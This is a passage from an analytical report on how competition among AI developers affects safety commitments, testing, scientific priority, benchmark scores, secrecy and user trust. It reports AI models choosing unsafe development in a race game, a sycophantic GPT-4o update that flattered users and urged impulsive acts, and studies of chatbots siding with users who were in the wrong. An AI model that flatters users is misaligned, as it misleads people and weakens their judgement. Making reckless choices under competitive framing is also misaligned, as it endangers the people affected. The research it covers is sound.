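Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and some revisions tightened it. In April 2026, for instance, the company gave the trust that chooses most of its directors the power to approve outside reviewers. The table shows four changes that relaxed a requirement or could relax one.

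| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full risk assessments at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| May 2025 | No requirement to secure models against sophisticated insiders at the level then in use | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | No promise to stop alone if the risk is too high | A collective action problem among developers |
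| July 2026 | AI-driven research counts as a dramatic acceleration only if overall progress speeds up | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Competition appears among the stated reasons only in February 2026. The technical reasons given for the other changes are plausible. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and said the delay had made the tests better. But such reasons would also appeal to a company in a hurry, and a reader of the policy can't tell how much hurry influenced the changes.

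Since February, Anthropic has kept at least some of its new promises. It published a long risk report in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October, almost three months early.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had a share sale pending and hundreds of billions of dollars in bills ahead, which the delayed models would help to pay. Its decision is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of competition, in which commercial pressure makes developers less careful.

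Anthropic also loses less from the pause than it appears to. It had just regained first place on the Intelligence Index, and a leader loses less by waiting than a company that is trying to catch up. A pause in general release need not stop a developer from training models or using them in its own research. The real test of Anthropic's willingness to wait will come if a rival takes the lead while the pause is still in force.

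### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust those requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

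There is a real argument for such a clause. One firm's care lowers the risk much less when its rival is already fast, as in the worked example of the last section. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI's safeguards mostly lead them to use that model instead. The danger is that the least careful developer could set the standard for everyone. A developer that stays slightly more protective than a reckless rival may still be much less protective than it was before. The requirement to announce an adjustment means that outsiders should at least learn of it, which they can't expect with most shortcuts.

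A developer could cut testing time without outsiders noticing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests linked this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both could be true, since a company that can test faster can use the time saved to release sooner or to test more.

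Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been experimental, and did not name competition as the reason for the delay. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, but it means customers and researchers start using the model before they can check what its developer found.

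The strongest evidence so far concerns safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both openly made some of theirs depend on what rivals do. The evidence on testing is weaker because it rests on people's accounts of a process that companies rarely describe in full.

### Can an experiment show the effect?

Researchers can use games to study how people behave in a race, since they can't randomly assign companies to one. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

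In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

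The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who won after choosing unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

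Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who like taking risks would play less safely. Neither prediction held. People in the 60% and 90% groups did play somewhat more safely than those in a 10% group, which the researchers added later.

The researchers then searched the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had just done so. Even this pattern is not certain, because in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

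The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of an unsafe choice. Averaged over all situations, falling behind made no clear difference. The experiment therefore does not prove that developers cut safety when they fall behind.

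The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. The researchers varied the risk and kept the race the same. To measure the effect of the race, they would need a comparison group that made the same choices without a rival, or one that received the prize by lottery.

The game captures an important feature of competition between AI developers, since both players and developers gain less from being careful when their rivals aren't. Otherwise the two are very different. Players could see every choice their rivals made, while developers mostly can't see how long their rivals test. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who caused them, with no harm to bystanders. Companies also have customers, regulators and reputations to consider, and their decisions pass through many people who may disagree.

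The winner-takes-all prize makes unsafe choices especially tempting. In a nine-round race in the riskiest group, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe can expect 59 points. A player who makes just one unsafe choice wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. A half-step lead is rarely worth that much to an AI developer, which may hold first place for only a few weeks.

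In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-player game with seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as players. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. These differences are weak evidence of the companies' own attitudes, since another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose unsafe development 54% of the time.

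The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a separate comprehension test to one small, older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven newer models may have done better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

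The effect of falling behind was also inconsistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, and it chose unsafe development 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. If companies come to rely on AI models for decisions about speed and safety, the wording of the instructions could matter as much as the state of the race.

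### What experts expect

Expert judgement is a second substitute for direct evidence. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from many countries in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

The experts rated 24 kinds of risk on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm), assuming that governments and companies carried on as before. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. The average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

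A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. A loss of that size is far easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths, and we can't tell from the average which of them an expert had in mind.

The experts thought that practical countermeasures would help. Even with these in place, they gave each of five risks, including the concentration of power, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance for competitive dynamics between 5% and 10%. This suggests that they think policy can change the race more than it can change the concentration of power.

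The survey can't settle whether competition has already made developers less careful, because the experts judged future harm. They also worked from the AI Risk Repository's definition, which assumes that racing is dangerous, so an expert who doubted this could show it only by giving a low rating. The high ratings are good evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence about how companies have behaved.

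### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also make developers more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways in which one company can raise the standards of others. It can publish safety techniques that competitors then adopt, attract talented people with responsible practices that competitors then have to match, and tell the public about risks, which improves outside oversight.

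Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each of these people to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

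The shortage of researchers that makes developers hurry can also make them more careful. If a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads, and enough of them care about safety, a careless company has to pay more for staff or lose them. This pressure requires no law or agreement between competitors, and it works even on companies whose leaders don't care about safety, as long as they care about hiring.

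Safety practices have spread between developers in this way. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both were responses to its example. It also says that some companies now use filters against biological weapons similar to its own, and that its policy helped to inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Such laws matter because they require a company's rivals to follow a practice that it adopted voluntarily.

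However, Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and governments were also pressing companies to adopt such frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. Imitation can also lower standards, which is why GovAI worried about what other companies would do after Anthropic weakened its pledge.

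Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Businesses don't want AI models that leak their data, delete their files or embarrass them in front of customers. In September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 that had each brought in more than $10 million. Buyers of that size can test products, negotiate terms and leave. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its competitors, and it still grew twelvefold in a year and topped the rankings.

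But Anthropic might have grown just as fast on the quality of its models alone. Amodei himself writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the business its caution attracted did not fully make up for what it gave up. Buyers also give little reward for care they can't observe, as the last section explained.

Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's critics think the second effect is larger. When Anthropic activated part of its safety policy in November 2026, the Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing toward AI that can improve itself, Techkoll reported.

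The recruitment mechanism could weaken as AI models take over more research. Developers that need fewer researchers have less reason to care what researchers think of their safety practices. Amodei's argument may therefore describe the past better than the next few years, when the stakes are likely to be higher.

### How to tell competition from other causes

Companies' own explanations are useful but incomplete. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample did not include several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed. But if large companies rarely mention this risk, a developer's silence about competition is poor evidence that competition played no part in its decisions.

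The most important alternative explanation is that developers changed their beliefs about risk. A company that comes to think its models are less dangerous can reasonably relax its rules, whether or not it has rivals. Anthropic's statements in early 2026 don't fit this explanation, because its concern seems to have grown even as it weakened its commitment. It wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Two weeks before it dropped its pledge, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a dangerous level of skill at AI research.

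Infeasibility explains the change better. Anthropic pointed to a report by the research organization RAND, which described security against the most capable national spy agencies as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would also have had to either revise a promise it couldn't keep or stop, but it could have stopped for a year without losing its market. Competition and infeasibility probably both contributed, and Kaplan's remark about rivals suggests that competition led Anthropic to revise the promise instead of stopping.

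Comparing test lengths across launches could help show whether competition or better tools have shortened testing. Competition should shorten tests most just before a launch that a rival threatens to beat, whereas better tools should shorten them about equally for all launches, without users finding more serious faults after release. The lead changed hands several times in autumn 2026, so there are enough cases to begin. Researchers would need to know when each developer started and finished its tests, what it found, and which problems it left unfixed. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees, could record this.

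Internal messages would be more direct evidence. An email in which a manager cuts a test short because a competitor is about to launch would establish that competition was the cause in that case, much as the 2023 Microsoft email showed what one executive thought about delay. But such messages usually become public through lawsuits, leaks or official investigations, so the public record is skewed towards cases where something went wrong and rarely includes emails in which a manager decided to wait.

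Amodei's account of a race to the top needs the same scrutiny. It would gain support if safety practices had spread before any government asked for them, and spread first to the companies that were losing recruits because they lacked them. Anthropic could supply part of the evidence, since it knows which companies its candidates turned down and what reasons they gave.

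## What happens when developers compete to discover and publish first?

Credit is the main reward in science, and most of the credit for a discovery goes to the first person to publish it. Scientists must reveal a discovery to claim it, so this custom lets others check and use the results. It also gives scientists a reason to hurry. AI companies now compete for discoveries and for places on public rankings too, and they have far more money than a university department.

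### Why fear of a rival lowers quality

Suppose a paper would earn its author 100 units of credit if published today, or 105 after another month of checking. If a rival publishes first during that month, the author gets only half of the 105. The expected credit from waiting is 105 − 52.5p, where p is the chance that the rival publishes first, so the author should wait only if p is below about 9.5%. A careful scientist who thinks the chance is 20% will publish now, even though everyone who uses the paper would prefer the better version.

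The real penalty for coming second seems to be smaller than in this example, at least in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners of such races get more attention, but the losing teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) then examined how the fear of losing a race affects the quality of research. In their model, researchers can't see each other's progress. Promising projects attract more teams, which gives each team more reason to rush. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their lowest-quality work on the most important projects.

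Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The archive includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so they could measure quality without relying on opinion. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts known before researchers began work on it. Their main sample had 20,434 structures, about 16,200 of them from ordinary university and company laboratories.

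In those laboratories, a high-potential protein (at the 90th percentile) was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than a low-potential one (at the 10th), compared with a base rate of about 6%. Researchers finished work on the high-potential protein about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

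Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule shrank the difference in quality by only about 10%, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A better test compares ordinary laboratories with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to map many proteins for others to use. These groups published papers on just 19% of their structures, against 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they had much less to lose from coming second. They spent more time on promising proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply. From these differences, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved just over four months.

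Structures that turned out to be in a race were finished about five months sooner but were not measurably worse than the others, which fits less neatly with the other findings. Hill and Stein argue that quality depends on whether researchers fear a rival, and that an actual race is a poor measure of that fear. Their survey supports this explanation. They asked researchers in several fields to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish sooner and run fewer checks. These were only stated intentions, but because of the random assignment, differences in project difficulty can't explain the result.

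About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of the resolution that one specialist proposed as a standard for drug design. Other teams later recover most of the lost quality by solving the same protein again, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

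### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, AI laboratories raced to be first with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

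About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released proofs of several closely related results. The most important concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1 its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, took about 50 hours to prove blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the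 proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless confirmed that reports of success by Anthropic's models had prompted the attempt, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the computing cost several million dollars. That is more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim. The company wanted to learn what its model could do and to show the world the result.

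Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than a rumour. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that he questioned whether the company had raced to pursue an approach it knew of from the pair's work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, but Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used them.

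OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely".

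The two sides also disagree about a private call on September 6. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck says he never tried to take away credit for Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations, and Altman defended Bubeck's conduct. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either version. The agents' logs and the data terms of the accounts the pair used could settle some of the dispute.

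On either account, commercial rivalry made it harder to decide who should be an author. Bubeck himself says he told Buckmaster it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The dispute also shows that mathematicians who use a frontier model give their drafts to a company that may be working on the same problem, whereas protein researchers could keep theirs from rival laboratories.

OpenAI concedes priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and claims it on Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. The method combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. By 2023 it had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman,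 who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The most visible credit goes to whoever takes the last step, and a company that can set 10,000 agents to work within days of a rumour is well placed to take it.

### What computer-checked proofs change

Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by August 22 and planned to spend longer on a readable version. After OpenAI heard about their progress, Buckmaster and Alpöge felt they had to publish early. Buckmaster called one of the resulting papers "AI slop" and apologized for it. The researchers in Hill and Stein's survey also said they would cut their work short if they expected a rival, but they would have skipped checks that protect the accuracy of their results. Lean had already verified the Euler proof, so the hurry damaged only the explanation.

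Lean, a computer proof checker, can establish that a proof is valid, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. They may also disagree about whether it was the right question. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The proof relies on an outside force, so it does not show that a fluid can blow up by itself.

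OpenAI again tested how well such work can be checked on October 6, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model and reported progress on 372 unsolved problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions.

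OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day, a rate of 0.4%. Mathematicians could not have read all the papers in that time, so the rate is better evidence of how fast OpenAI corrects errors than of how many there were. Only about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI left the work of checking the rest to others. A company spokesperson said that it welcomed scrutiny and that such corrections normally improve research papers.

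Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. A group whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association called it a show of power that nobody in the field had asked for, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Journal editors were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet, Scientific American reported, and many of these used human ideas without crediting their sources. When writing a proof takes much less effort than reading one, whoever publishes first gets the credit while others have to do the vetting.

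Whether an unexplained proof is poor science depends on what mathematics is for. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, who see a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. They treat solving problems as a means to understanding, and warn that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced the declaration three days after OpenAI's proof, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

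Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but says that many mathematicians, himself included, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb, and expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. They may be able to, but the priority race gives them little reward for it, because someone else has already received the credit by the time they start.

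### Benchmark scores as a second prize

AI developers also compete for first place on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A high score can attract customers and investors within days. A developer can run many tests and publish only the best result, which improves its score without improving its model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few developers could test several private variants of a model and reveal only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

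Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the variants also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. The score misleads when readers don't know how many attempts it took, or when the developer releases a different variant from the one it tested. Meta did the latter with Llama 4. An experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place, while the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

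Singh and colleagues found that access to data was a second advantage. Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. Whatever their motives, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that a developer that sees more of a test's questions can train for that test.

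The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more models, and they tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode. They have since built a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied. Other testers, including Artificial Analysis, now rely more on questions that developers cannot see. This makes it difficult to train for a test, but a developer can still try many variants and announce the best.

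Selective reporting doesn't affect whether a checked proof is valid, but the number of attempts still matters for judging the model. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems before it posted the 722 manuscripts, according to Mowshowitz, so the 372 on which it reported progress were about 9% of the total. A reader who saw only the successes would think the model far more reliable than it was. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, warns policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, as TNW reported.

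### Secrecy and copying

A mathematician must publish a theorem to get credit for it, but a company can profit from a better training method without telling anyone, and publishing it would help rivals. Developers racing to make discoveries therefore publish theorems but keep their training methods secret. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof and even the number of messages its agents had exchanged, but it did not explain how it had trained the model that found the proof.

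In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. That is a long time for a company that fears losing its lead, since the best Chinese developers are about six months behind the American leaders.

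The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores how much developers disclose about their data, computing power and models, and about the models' effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Rivalry is also unlikely to be the only cause, because developers that disclose their training data risk copyright lawsuits. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the most advanced models.

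Distillation gives developers another reason for secrecy. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, which can transfer some of the rival model's abilities at a small fraction of the original cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could see the traffic, but outsiders can't tell from these numbers how much the exchanges contributed to the Chinese models' abilities.

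Easy copying makes a lead less valuable, which should weaken the incentive to race, as in the two-firm example earlier. But easy copying also tempts developers to hide whatever would help a copier most. In 2024, OpenAI decided not to show users the full written reasoning of its o1 model, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outside safety researchers could have used that reasoning to look for signs of deception. Some disclosure laws now limit how much developers can keep secret, but they mostly cover safety practices, not training methods.

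### What the race gains

The fear of being second also leads people to make and release discoveries sooner. OpenAI's rumour-driven effort settled a famous problem within a week, and Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results earlier than they had planned. An early result can be worth more than a polished one. When the coronavirus pandemic began, researchers needed a structure of the virus's spike protein quickly, and a better one a year later would have been much less useful. The first paper to describe the structure has since received more than 10,000 citations, according to Hill and Stein.

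Some duplicated work is also useful. When a second team solves the same protein structure, it can expose errors in the first team's version, and this repeat work eventually restores most of the quality lost to racing. The two Euler proofs covered different cases by different methods, so mathematicians learned more from having both than they would have from a second check of the same proof.

Having a second team repeat the work is more useful when there are few other ways to check it. Repetition adds little certainty to a theorem whose proof has been checked by Lean, a proof-checking program. No equivalent tool exists for a developer's report that its model is safe to release, so outsiders can test the report only by repeating the developer's experiments. To do that, they need access and details that competing developers prefer to withhold.

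## What happens when developers compete for users' attention and trust?

Most users can't run their own tests of an AI model, so they judge it mainly by how good its answers seem. People often like answers that agree with them. A developer competing for users therefore has a reason to build a model that agrees too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy could affect many people, since ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

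### How a chatbot comes to flatter

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, and then on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers to many questions, and the developer scores them, partly from people's ratings, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before launch, the developer may also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If people favor answers that agree with them, that preference can influence both the training and the decision to launch, even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

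Competition makes it riskier for developers to correct users. To use invented numbers, suppose each user is wrong in one conversation out of five, and each correction carries a 2% chance that the user leaves for a more agreeable rival. After 100 conversations per user, the developer would have lost about a third of its users. A developer without rivals could correct its users with much less risk of losing them.

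On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a strongly sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

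Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it did well in the automated pre-launch tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the launch "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own written goals for its models.

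OpenAI did not mention competitors in its explanation, and a company without competitors would also want satisfied users. But the episode does show that user approval can outweigh expert doubts in a launch decision. It also suggests a limit to flattery, because the update drew a public backlash and lasted only days, although a less flattering version might have stayed in place.

But ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the sycophancy therefore seems to come from the text and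 example answers that developers choose. But none of the three models is a mass-market product, so the study doesn't show how much live ratings and A/B tests add to sycophancy in a product like ChatGPT.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

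The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly gave each person a version that treated the person's behaviour as justified or one that treated it as unjustified. After eight rounds of messages, people with the flattering version felt 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

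When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they added an experiment in which some people believed a human had written the advice. People who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The evidence that people prefer flattery is weaker than it looks, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned the user. People may prefer flattery to condemnation and still like balanced advice best.

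Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to one of the chatbots. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in conversations with the more sycophantic one.

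People liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

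These results are consistent with people preferring mild flattery. If so, competition will make chatbots neither increasingly sycophantic nor impartial.

Ordinary flattery also did less damage than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary chatbot instead brought their decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them useful information. This effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. Information may help less in a quarrel with a friend, where no fact settles who was right and the user's self-image is at stake.

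It is hard to tell from one conversation what keeps people using a chatbot for months. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people stopped using AI for emotional matters because of its flattery. But flattery could also keep users by making conversation with other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such a loss of appeal over time.

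### Does competition make answers more accurate?

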